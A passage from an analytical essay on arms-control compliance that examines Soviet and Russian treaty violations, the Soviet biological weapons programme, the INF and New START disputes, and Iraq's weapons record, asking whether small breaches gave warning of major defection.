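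A declassified part of the full study, in the Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*, adds that Soviet violations had become markedly more frequent since 1972, which the committee found especially disturbing. But the superpowers also began signing detailed agreements in quick succession that year, so there were many more rules to break. It is also hard to judge intent from the committee's count of Soviet breaches without a similar count for states that were keeping their central promises. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 commentary, provides a small comparison of this kind. It cites a State Department review of the seven years to 1979, during which the United States raised eight compliance questions about the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union raised six about the United States, and the two sides settled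 all fourteen in their joint commission.

The argument had practical consequences. Reagan named the continuing pattern of violations as his main reason for dropping the SALT limits in May 1986.

### How the nuclear charges have fared

The charge about nuclear tests has fared worst. The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so its analysts estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves, drawing on their experience in Nevada. The estimates were so uncertain that the two governments had agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Seismologists objected that the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1987 the administration kept its finding of a likely violation but admitted it was reviewing its methods. A year later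 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, after adding rules for measuring explosions on site.

The encryption dispute was about what a rule in SALT II meant. During a test flight, a missile radios back technical data, known as telemetry, and the other side listens in. The treaty let each side encrypt this data except where doing so impeded verification. Soviet engineers clearly encrypted a great deal of it. Senator James McClure, a Republican critic of the treaty, put the share at 95 to 100 per cent in a list printed in the Congressional Record in February 1984. The treaty did not specify which data the other side needed, so Soviet officials could argue that they were within the rule. START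 removed most of the ambiguity in 1991 by banning telemetry encryption in nearly all tests. Of the nuclear disputes, this one came closest to access refusal, because encryption kept the other side from checking.

SALT II also allowed each country one new type of light long-range missile. The Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its new type, then began testing the single-warhead SS-25 in February 1983. It called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13, a 1960s design. A missile counted as new if it differed from an older one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry towards its target. American officials thought the SS-25's throw-weight was much too large. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had miscalculated the throw-weight of the SS-13.

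The main contemporary rebuttal of the administration's case was the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), by John Pike and Jonathan Rich. They pointed out that the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13 and so could not prove the charge. They also suspected that Soviet negotiators had planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole when they drafted the rule. By 1987 the administration was calling the SS-25 a definite violation. It was probably right that the missile broke the rule, since the figures the Soviet Union later declared under START gave the SS-25 a considerably larger throw-weight than the SS-13. But the breach mattered less than the charge implied. Pike and Rich noted that many American officials and analysts favoured a move to mobile missiles with one warhead, like the SS-25, because they are hard to destroy and less useful for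 a surprise attack.

The SS-16 was another mobile missile, which the Soviet Union had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy. American officials suspected that it had some at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia. McClure alleged that there were 100 to 200. Pike and Rich called the evidence meagre and the issue the least important of the SALT charges. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985), in the Boston Globe, reported that American intelligence officials regarded the missile's test programme as a failure and said that nobody had tested one for ten years. Yet some Russian accounts published since the Cold War describe SS-16 launchers on duty at Plesetsk until the mid-1980s. If they are accurate, one of the worst-supported charges was partly true, though the force was small and the Soviet Union later retired it.

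### Yellow rain

The most serious charge in the reports, after the biological weapons programme itself, was that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins for use in war. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia said that aircraft had released a yellow substance and that people then fell ill and died. An American laboratory reported finding trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds, in a few samples. In September 1981 the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, publicly accused the Soviet Union and its allies.

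The evidence weakened as more people examined it. British government laboratories and the US Army's own chemists tested many more samples without finding the toxins. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen, and identified them as the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers to defecate in flight. American investigators who went back to the refugees found many of the original stories inconsistent.

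None of this changed the official finding. Reagan's 1987 report acknowledged that new studies had produced "no positive results" and concluded that there was therefore no basis for amending the earlier judgement. This reasoning was wrong, because failing to find toxins that a search should have found makes the charge less likely to be true. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, but most scientists who have studied the samples reject it.

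### The critics' reply

Pike and Rich thought most of the alleged violations lay at the fringes of the treaties, where the Soviet Union was exploiting loopholes, as it had before and would again. Even if every charge were true, they argued, the violations would amount to "not much". The United States had about 5,000 warheads on submarines that the Soviet Union could hardly hope to find, and none of the alleged violations threatened them. SALT II was due to expire in December 1985, so a forbidden missile gained the Soviet Union a few years at most. They thought the greater danger was that the United States would respond by abandoning the treaties, which would free the Soviet Union to build far more than it could by cheating.

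Gloria Duffy, an arms control specialist, took a similar view in 1986. In Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment described a regular pattern in which Soviet officials exploited an ambiguity in a treaty and opponents of arms control then called the practice a violation. The administration also had defenders. *Soviet violations broader than told* (Acres, 1984), in the Washington Times, cited sources who said the administration had much stronger evidence than it had published.

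The critics were mostly right that the nuclear breaches mattered little, though they were too generous to the Soviet Union on some of the facts. Pike and Rich, for instance, found the Soviet account of the Krasnoyarsk radar fairly credible and thought the radar was meant to guide anti-satellite weapons. A more serious weakness was that they analysed only five of the seven charges and left chemical and biological weapons for a later issue. *Great strategic debate*, an article in the journal Foreign Policy, did cover the Biological Weapons Convention, citing it as one of three agreements whose history showed that cheating had brought no significant advantage.

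### The programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of biological agents and toxins, except in small quantities for protective or other peaceful purposes. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, and members had until that December to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. The treaty has no inspectors. According to the General Advisory Committee, the Soviet ambassador had argued in 1970 that verification was impossible in practice because it would need controllers in every laboratory.

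The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and its leaders decided to expand the work at about the time it signed the Convention. Soviet biologists had told them that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe him. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. By the 1980s the whole programme, which also involved military laboratories and several other ministries, employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites.

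Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics. Much of the programme consisted of factories that were ready to start production if war threatened. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a single wartime campaign, and that the military had kept 20 tonnes of smallpox virus. Outsiders have never fully confirmed these figures, but other former officials and visits by foreign experts support his general account.

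The biological weapons programme was a major defection by any definition. The Soviet Union had promised to give up this whole class of weapons and instead built what was probably the largest such programme in history.

American intelligence knew about part of the programme. The General Advisory Committee concluded that the Soviet Union had expanded its facilities between signing the Convention and ratifying it, and named Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk among the sites still operating after the December 1975 deadline. Censors have removed most of the supporting evidence from the declassified copy, so its strength is hard to judge. But the committee's date for the start of the expansion fits well with insiders' later accounts.

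### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people over the next few weeks. The city had a military biological laboratory, Compound 19, and émigrés soon reported an accident there. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government said that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

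The explanation was false but not absurd, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people do catch it from meat. Swallowed spores damage the gut and inhaled spores attack the chest, so the victims' bodies could show how they had been infected. But the KGB confiscated hospital records, and for years no independent investigator could visit the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present the meat story in detail. Meselson, who had been right about yellow rain, was among the American scientists who found it plausible. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department review of the whole series of reports, notes that American officials recorded these new details in 1988 as one sign of a general thaw.

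Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. Their findings, published in 1993, showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 to find out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, and animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. The team published its results in 1994, and few people have defended the meat story since.

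### The defectors and the admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His description of the network convinced British and American officials that it was much larger than they had thought. Their governments pressed Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviet hosts kept the visitors out of some rooms and gave implausible explanations of others. Alibek helped to manage that deception before he emigrated to the United States in 1992.

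Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, acknowledged the programme early in 1992 and banned further work on it in April. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the Communist Party's chief official in the region. According to Ford, Russia accepted that it had inherited the Soviet offensive programme, but the United States has never been satisfied that Russia dismantled all of it.

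### Did the small breaches give warning?

The pattern argument was right in one important way, because Soviet leaders were willing to break a treaty's central promise on a grave matter and lie about it for almost two decades. People who inferred from the smaller disputes that no Soviet promise could be trusted were closer to the truth about biological weapons than people who thought the Soviets only exploited loopholes.

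The argument worked much less well as a method of prediction. The small disputes were mainly about missiles, radars and nuclear tests, and nothing in them pointed to biological weapons. The administration inferred the biological programme from separate intelligence about suspect facilities and from the Sverdlovsk outbreak, not from encrypted telemetry or an oversized missile. When the argument was used to make a specific forecast from smaller breaches, as with the nationwide missile defence, the forecast was wrong. The administration also weakened its best charge, the biological programme, by combining it in a single finding with its worst, yellow rain. Readers who had good reason to doubt the yellow rain charge were likely to doubt the other as well.

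The dates also count against the idea that minor breaches predict major defection. The Soviet Union was expanding its biological programme before the 150-kiloton limit applied in 1976, before both countries signed SALT II in 1979, and before the SS-25 first flew in 1983. Radioactive debris from Soviet tests had been crossing the border since the 1960s, but some American tests had leaked as well. The major defection began at about the time the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, with no series of minor breaches leading up to it. Most of the minor breaches happened later, so they couldn't have served as an early warning.

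The Convention imposed few minor duties that a state could breach. It required no inspections or routine reports on laboratories, and its members did not agree to exchange information annually until 1986. A state could therefore violate it on a huge scale without filing a late report or turning an inspector away. At least until 1979, the Soviet programme counts as a miss, meaning a major violation that no minor breach had signalled. Even then, the warning came from an accident in the forbidden work and from the Soviet refusal to let outsiders investigate it.

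The lack of inspection may also explain why the Soviet Union cheated so heavily on the Biological Weapons Convention and so modestly on the nuclear treaties. American satellites could count missile silos and photograph a radar, but they could not identify what was growing inside a fermenter. If this explanation is right, the chance of being caught mattered more than a general Soviet disposition to cheat. One country's record cannot settle the matter, however, since Soviet leaders may simply have valued biological weapons more than a few extra missiles.

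Correcting a small breach also did not mean that the large one had ended. In October 1989, the month Pasechnik defected, Shevardnadze publicly admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation, but the Soviet government kept denying the biological weapons programme until the Soviet Union dissolved.

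## Russia's 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

After May 2001 the INF Treaty, like the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors. Russia then developed the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States says the treaty banned, and the dispute ended the treaty in 2019. If the American charge is right, the missile was a major defection, because giving up such missiles was the treaty's central promise. American critics argued afterwards, much as Reagan's officials had in the 1980s, that Russia's smaller violations of other treaties were part of the same pattern. Most of those violations can be dated, so it is possible to check whether they came before the missile.

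### What the treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. Missiles launched from ships or aircraft remained legal. Anderson and Nelson explain in *The INF Treaty* (2019) that the ban was so specific because it settled a European crisis. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach almost all of NATO's European members, and NATO responded by stationing American missiles in Western Europe. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

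Inspectors could visit missile bases, storage centres and repair sites, and each country kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in the other. These rights ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone, and each side then had to rely on its own satellites and other remote sensors. Podvig and Woolf add that the inspection rules suited the missiles of the 1980s and gave inspectors no way to check the features of a new one, and that the treaty defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely.

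The treaty's compliance record was good until then. Ford mentions some early problems, including Soviet transfers of SS-23 missiles to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, but the two sides resolved them all. The American compliance reports of 2010 to 2013 recorded no new issues, though the United States later said that Russia had been flight-testing the banned missile for years by then.

### Two sets of tests

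The fullest public account comes from Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, his opening statement to reporters in November 2018, when he oversaw the American intelligence agencies. He described the following steps:

1. Probably by the mid-2000s, the Novator design bureau began secret work on the 9M729. It closely resembled other missiles that Novator was developing at the time.
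2. Russia fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles that a country meant to put on ships or aircraft.
3. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres. A ground-launched missile that could fly no farther than that would have been legal.
4. By combining the results, Russia obtained a missile that could fly to a forbidden range and leave from a truck. It had finished the tests by 2015 and had several battalions of the missile in the field by late 2018.

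Each test could look legal on its own, and Russia's tests of permitted missiles at the same site made the violation even harder to detect. Russia violated the treaty by using the same missile in the fixed-launcher and mobile-launcher tests. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States agreed that Russia had never fired the 9M729 to a forbidden range from its mobile launcher, while Russia apparently insisted that the missile on the fixed launcher was a different one.

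Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the two missiles were identical. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion, but never with Russia or the public, so outsiders can't verify that the missiles were identical. The charge is still probably true, since Russia never answered questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

Russia concealed this breach, unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Soviet planners expected the Americans to find. A government that arranges its tests to look legal probably knows what the rule means and has decided to break it. Coats thought Russia wanted to build the missiles quietly while the United States remained bound by the treaty.

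### Denial and withdrawal

American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose talks. The treaty's consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, did not meet to discuss technical details until late 2016. The United States publicly named the 9M729 in late 2017 and described its tests a year later. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach. It gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

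Russia always denied testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a forbidden range and complained that it had seen no evidence. Coats said that Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its name, and then claimed that it could not fly that far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), American officials said they had given Russia the internal name of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. These details were surely enough for Russia to identify the missile, but they did not prove that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests. Unlike in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the two governments never agreed on the basic facts.

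In January 2019 Russia's defence and foreign ministries held a briefing to show that the missile was legal. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported an American spokeswoman's reply that nothing Russia could "do, show or say" would change the fact that it had already tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres. She was right that displaying a missile does little to show how far an earlier one flew. Under the American position, Russia could save the treaty only by destroying the missiles. Podvig and Woolf write that the Obama administration had apparently been willing to treat the violation as inadvertent, but only if Russia admitted it first.

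Russia made three complaints of its own. The United States used intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile-defence tests. It flew armed drones, which Russia thought resembled ground-launched cruise missiles. It also installed the Navy's Mk-41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, at missile-defence sites on land. Coats called the Russian charges false, and the United States denied that any of these programmes broke the treaty. But Russia had raised the targets and drones as early as 2000 and 2001, years before the 9M729 first flew, so it did not invent those complaints in reply to the American charge. None of the complaints would have excused the 9M729, but the one about the Mk-41 was the hardest to dismiss, because the treaty banned launchers as well as missiles and the difference between a legal and an illegal Mk-41 was hard to see from outside.

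Both countries have since gone beyond the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia's arsenal has grown beyond the 9M729, and that in October 2021 the American Precision Strike Missile flew farther than its original design limit of 499 kilometres.

### The red box

In 2007 Russia tested another missile that appeared to violate an arms control treaty, with almost no consequences. The 1991 START treaty barred each country from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. It also required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones, so that a country couldn't evade the rule by renaming a missile. Russia was then producing only one type of long-range land-based missile, the single-warhead Topol-M, and its older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out. Russia put several warheads on a Topol-M and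 declared the result a new type, the RS-24.

Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. By that measure it was worse than the Krasnoyarsk radar. Yet the United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue it.

Inspectors still had to be able to tell the new type of missile from the old one, but the two were essentially identical. Through the treaty's commission, Russia agreed to solve this by marking the RS-24's launchers distinctively and attaching a red-painted box to the front of each missile's container.

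No trouble over strategic weapons followed for years, although an analyst who judged intent by the size of the legal fault would have expected it. Ford, who harshly criticizes Russia's conduct elsewhere, calls strategic arms a success story and says that Russia consistently complied with START and its successors up to 2020, when he was writing. Both governments wanted to keep the treaty, and that mattered more than the fault. Russia declared its new missile instead of hiding it, and the United States looked for a way to accept it.

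However, the settlement is weaker evidence of Russian good faith than it may seem. Russia kept the missile and its warheads and only had to add some red paint, whereas the Soviet Union had to demolish a radar. Russia's willingness to settle also did not extend to every treaty. According to the United States, Russia was already developing the 9M729 in secret when it agreed to the red box.

### Had earlier lapses given warning?

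Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Brookes (2020) lists Russian violations of four major agreements in *Russian Security Agreement Violations Raise Concerns About Future Pacts with Moscow* and says they are most worrying when taken together. The four agreements are the INF Treaty, the ban on chemical weapons, and two treaties meant to reduce the fear of war in Europe.

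The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, balanced the two blocs' non-nuclear weapons and provided for inspections and exchanges of information. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, which the United States held the treaty did not allow. The immediate dispute was over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Russia had ratified an updated version of the treaty, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia kept promises it had made alongside the update.

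The Open Skies Treaty allows members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia violated the treaty by limiting flights to 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and by refusing a flight over a large military exercise in September 2019. The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020.

Most of the dates below come from Ford, who drew them from American compliance reports.

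| Date | Lapses under other treaties | The INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Open Skies restrictions that last until 2008 | By now Russia openly wants to end or change the treaty |
| Mid-2000s | Open Skies restrictions continue | Secret work on the 9M729 probably begins |
| 2007 | Russia suspends the conventional forces treaty | Russia tries to persuade other states to give up the same missiles |
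| 2008 | Last year of that period of Open Skies restrictions | Flight tests of the 9M729 begin |
| 2010 | Russia bars Open Skies flights near its border with breakaway parts of Georgia | American reports record no issue |
| 2013–14 | Further Open Skies restrictions | The United States raises the missile, then makes the charge public |

The 2007 suspension came too late to predict the decision to build the missile, which Russia had probably made at least a year earlier. The first Open Skies restrictions may have come before that decision, but their date, given only as "mid-2000s", is too vague to tell. Still, these lapses could have helped the United States find a violation already under way. The United States first complained about the 9M729 six years after the suspension, and an analyst who took the suspension as a reason to examine Russian missile tests more closely would have been right.

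Russia did not cheat on strategic arms, but its dislike of the INF Treaty was a specific clue that it might cheat there. The treaty bound only two of the countries that mattered to Russia, while others were acquiring the missiles it banned. Anderson and Nelson write that Russia decided to cheat after it tried and failed in 2007 to extend the treaty to other countries. The United States later dated the start of secret work to before that attempt, which suggests that Russia was developing a missile in case diplomacy failed. But open dislike of a treaty is not a reliable sign of cheating, since the United States came to dislike the ABM Treaty and left it lawfully.

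### New START without inspectors

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side declared its totals twice a year, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on up to ten of the other side's missiles a year. Russia met the 2018 deadline with 1,444 warheads, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

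The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty. His reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), was that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and would not convene the treaty's commission, but it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return.

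Russia also claimed that the United States was 101 over the limit on launchers and bombers. It said most of the excess came from 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers that the United States had converted improperly and then left out of its count.

Few countries have refused access so completely. If refusal were a reliable sign of breakout, Russia should have added warheads quickly once the inspectors were gone, since it had the means. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as the treaty expired, estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines.

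The available evidence suggests that it did not. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found with high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It added that Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a few warheads for part of the year. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security. Early in 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* stated that the United States had detected no breakout, though it had been unable to confirm for three years in a row that Russia stayed within the warhead limit.

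A small excess would reveal little about intent. The count changes whenever a missile goes into storage or a submarine enters long maintenance, so a country close to the limit could exceed it briefly without meaning to build up. Russia could have supplied the data to settle the question, but in December 2024 it declined even to discuss American concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a higher figure, about 1,718 deployed warheads in 2025. This does not show a violation, because the figure is a Federation of American Scientists estimate, not a treaty count, and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

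Fear of the American response may explain why Russia cheated on one treaty and largely kept the limits of the other. When Russia began work on the 9M729, the United States had no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles left to deploy. But it had plenty of spare strategic warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that it could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. The United States could therefore have easily answered a large Russian strategic build-up, and its satellites would probably have detected one.

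In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's Foreign Ministry first announced that neither country was bound any longer (WSOC-TV, *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*). A week later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Associated Press, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, 2026). In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). If Russia now adds warheads beyond the limits, it will break Lavrov's conditional promise but will not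 violate a treaty.

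## Iraq: a clean record before 1991 and a false alarm in 2003

Foreign governments twice misjudged Iraq by inferring large breaches, or their absence, from its record on small ones. Before 1991 Iraq passed its routine nuclear inspections while it worked secretly on a bomb. After the Gulf War of 1991 it obstructed inspectors and filed declarations that it later had to correct, and most governments concluded that it was still hiding banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, largely on that ground, and found no stockpiles.

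### What inspectors could see before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. Its declared nuclear facilities, mainly two research reactors and a small fuel plant, were at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA's team in Iraq, writes that before the war the agency knew only what it had learned by inspecting these facilities twice a year.

Routine inspections at the time covered only the material a state had declared. Inspectors had no routine right to enter other buildings, even nearby ones. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a secret plant.

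Iraq did not need to falsify its accounts of the declared fuel, because its scientists used other uranium in other buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha itself.

### What came to light after the war

Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The agency took charge of nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Both could go anywhere in the country.

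In June, Iraqi officials tried to move equipment out of the nuclear inspectors' reach. According to a 1991 IAEA report, they kept removing it even after the chief inspector ordered them to leave everything in place. The inspectors took photographs and concluded that Iraq had been enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation. This method sends electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so it can be collected separately. The United States used the method for its first uranium bomb but soon dropped it as inefficient. Few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive it. Iraq had one large plant running north of Baghdad and was building a second.

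Iraq had also worked on gas centrifuges and weapon design. In September 1991 inspectors found design documents in Baghdad. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days. Iraqi scientists also admitted that they had secretly irradiated uranium in a reactor that inspectors visited, and had separated about six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

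Iraq's boldest plan came to light only in 1995. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. They were already behind schedule when allied bombing stopped the work in January. An IAEA document calls the plan "a blatant and readily detectable violation", since inspectors would have noticed that the fuel was gone. But they had last checked it in November 1990, and with two visits a year, Iraq might have had months before the next inspection.

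On 18 July 1991 the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, the agency's first such finding. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly submitted the draft resolution. The IAEA told the Security Council that the Board reached the same conclusion on 13 September. According to IAEA minutes, Australia's representative on the Board said the discoveries showed that the agency could respond effectively to undeclared activity if it had the right tools. That was a fair point, but the tools in this case were unlimited access and the threat of renewed war.

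### Was there a breach to notice?

Nothing in Iraq's safeguards record before 1991 gave a warning. Its declared fuel was in place and it let the inspectors in. Iraq had broken small rules, though. It had secretly separated six grams of plutonium, a minor breach because that amount had almost no military value. Discovering this would have given an excellent warning, because a state has little reason to hide such work unless it wants the skill. But Iraq hid it as carefully as the main programme.

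Signs of Iraq's intentions appeared outside the safeguards system. Israel was worried enough to bomb Iraq's largest reactor in June 1981, before it had started up. That month Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an agency inspector, told the US Senate that inspections could not rule out a weapons effort at Tuwaitha. In March 1990 British customs officers stopped a shipment to Iraq of electrical parts suited to nuclear detonators. Iraq had also used chemical weapons against Iran, in breach of the Geneva Protocol, and against its own Kurdish citizens. Saddam's open breach of a major treaty was better evidence of his intentions than Iraq's clean record of accounting for its nuclear fuel.

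Intelligence agencies did suspect Iraq, but they underestimated its progress. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the Silberman-Robb Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush. In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack recalls watching his CIA colleagues make this mistake. After the Gulf War, the agency and several governments thought Iraq had been only a few years from a bomb.

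Iraq's clean record before 1991 should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether it was cheating. It would have passed inspections of its declared material even if it was doing secret work elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1. Iraq's early programme was a miss, like the Soviet biological programme, because minor breaches gave no warning of it. Safeguards gave Iraq many small duties to breach, but it could perform most of them with little effect on its secret work on a bomb.

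### Denial and disclosure, 1991 to 1998

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) gives the fullest explanation of what Iraq did next. Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, has used captured Iraqi records, Iraqi officials' private archives and UN inspectors' papers. Her Oxford lecture, *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), gives more detail.

In April 1991 Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything, because they did not think they could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought foreigners already knew, which covered much of its chemical weapons and missiles but not its nuclear or biological programmes. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up the cover stories for long.

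After the inspectors photographed the nuclear equipment in June, Hans Blix, then the head of the agency, offered Iraqi officials a way out by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution and not realised they had to declare it. They insisted that Iraq had never had a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted a few days later that it had. Inspectors came to call this pattern "cheat and retreat".

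Iraq made its most damaging mistake that summer, when it secretly burned, blew up or buried thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones instead of handing them over. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* notes that Saddam did not preserve the documents that could have proved the destruction. When Iraq began to admit it in 1992, inspectors could no longer establish how many weapons the country had once held. Several Iraqi officials separately explained that they had feared an attack if they admitted to still more weapons.

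In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was "almost certainly" defying the UN more to preserve future options than to conceal past misconduct. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgment reasonable for the time, but reports that nobody seriously reconsidered it afterwards. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told the American and British governments that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region and that only the accounting remained.

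The inspectors spoke too soon, because Iraq had disguised its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory and greatly enlarged it between 1992 and 1994. Early in 1995 UNSCOM presented strong evidence of a biological programme, and Iraqi leaders argued over what to admit. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to confess to get the sanctions lifted. Hussein Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons within its accounts of its chemical weapons, so a confession would reopen every file. In July they settled on an implausible compromise, in which Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied ever putting them into weapons.

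Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan the next month after a family quarrel. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they handed over the documents they had been hiding. Sceptics on the Security Council took this as more proof that Iraq was always hiding something. Iraq kept trying to win relief from sanctions until 1997, when Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, made clear that disarmament alone would not persuade the United States to lift them. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and none from UNSCOM or its successor returned for nearly four years.

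### The estimate and the search

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of specialists, searched the country and questioned captured officials. Charles Duelfer led the group when it reported in 2004, and the report's key findings begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*.

| Subject | The estimate of October 2002 | What the Survey Group found |
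|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and could build a weapon within the decade | Saddam ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq was producing again and probably had up to 500 tonnes | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; there was no credible sign of new production |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants to make agent | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and gave up the programme by 1996 |
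| Missiles | Some missiles exceeded the UN range limit | Some did, and engineers had designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km |

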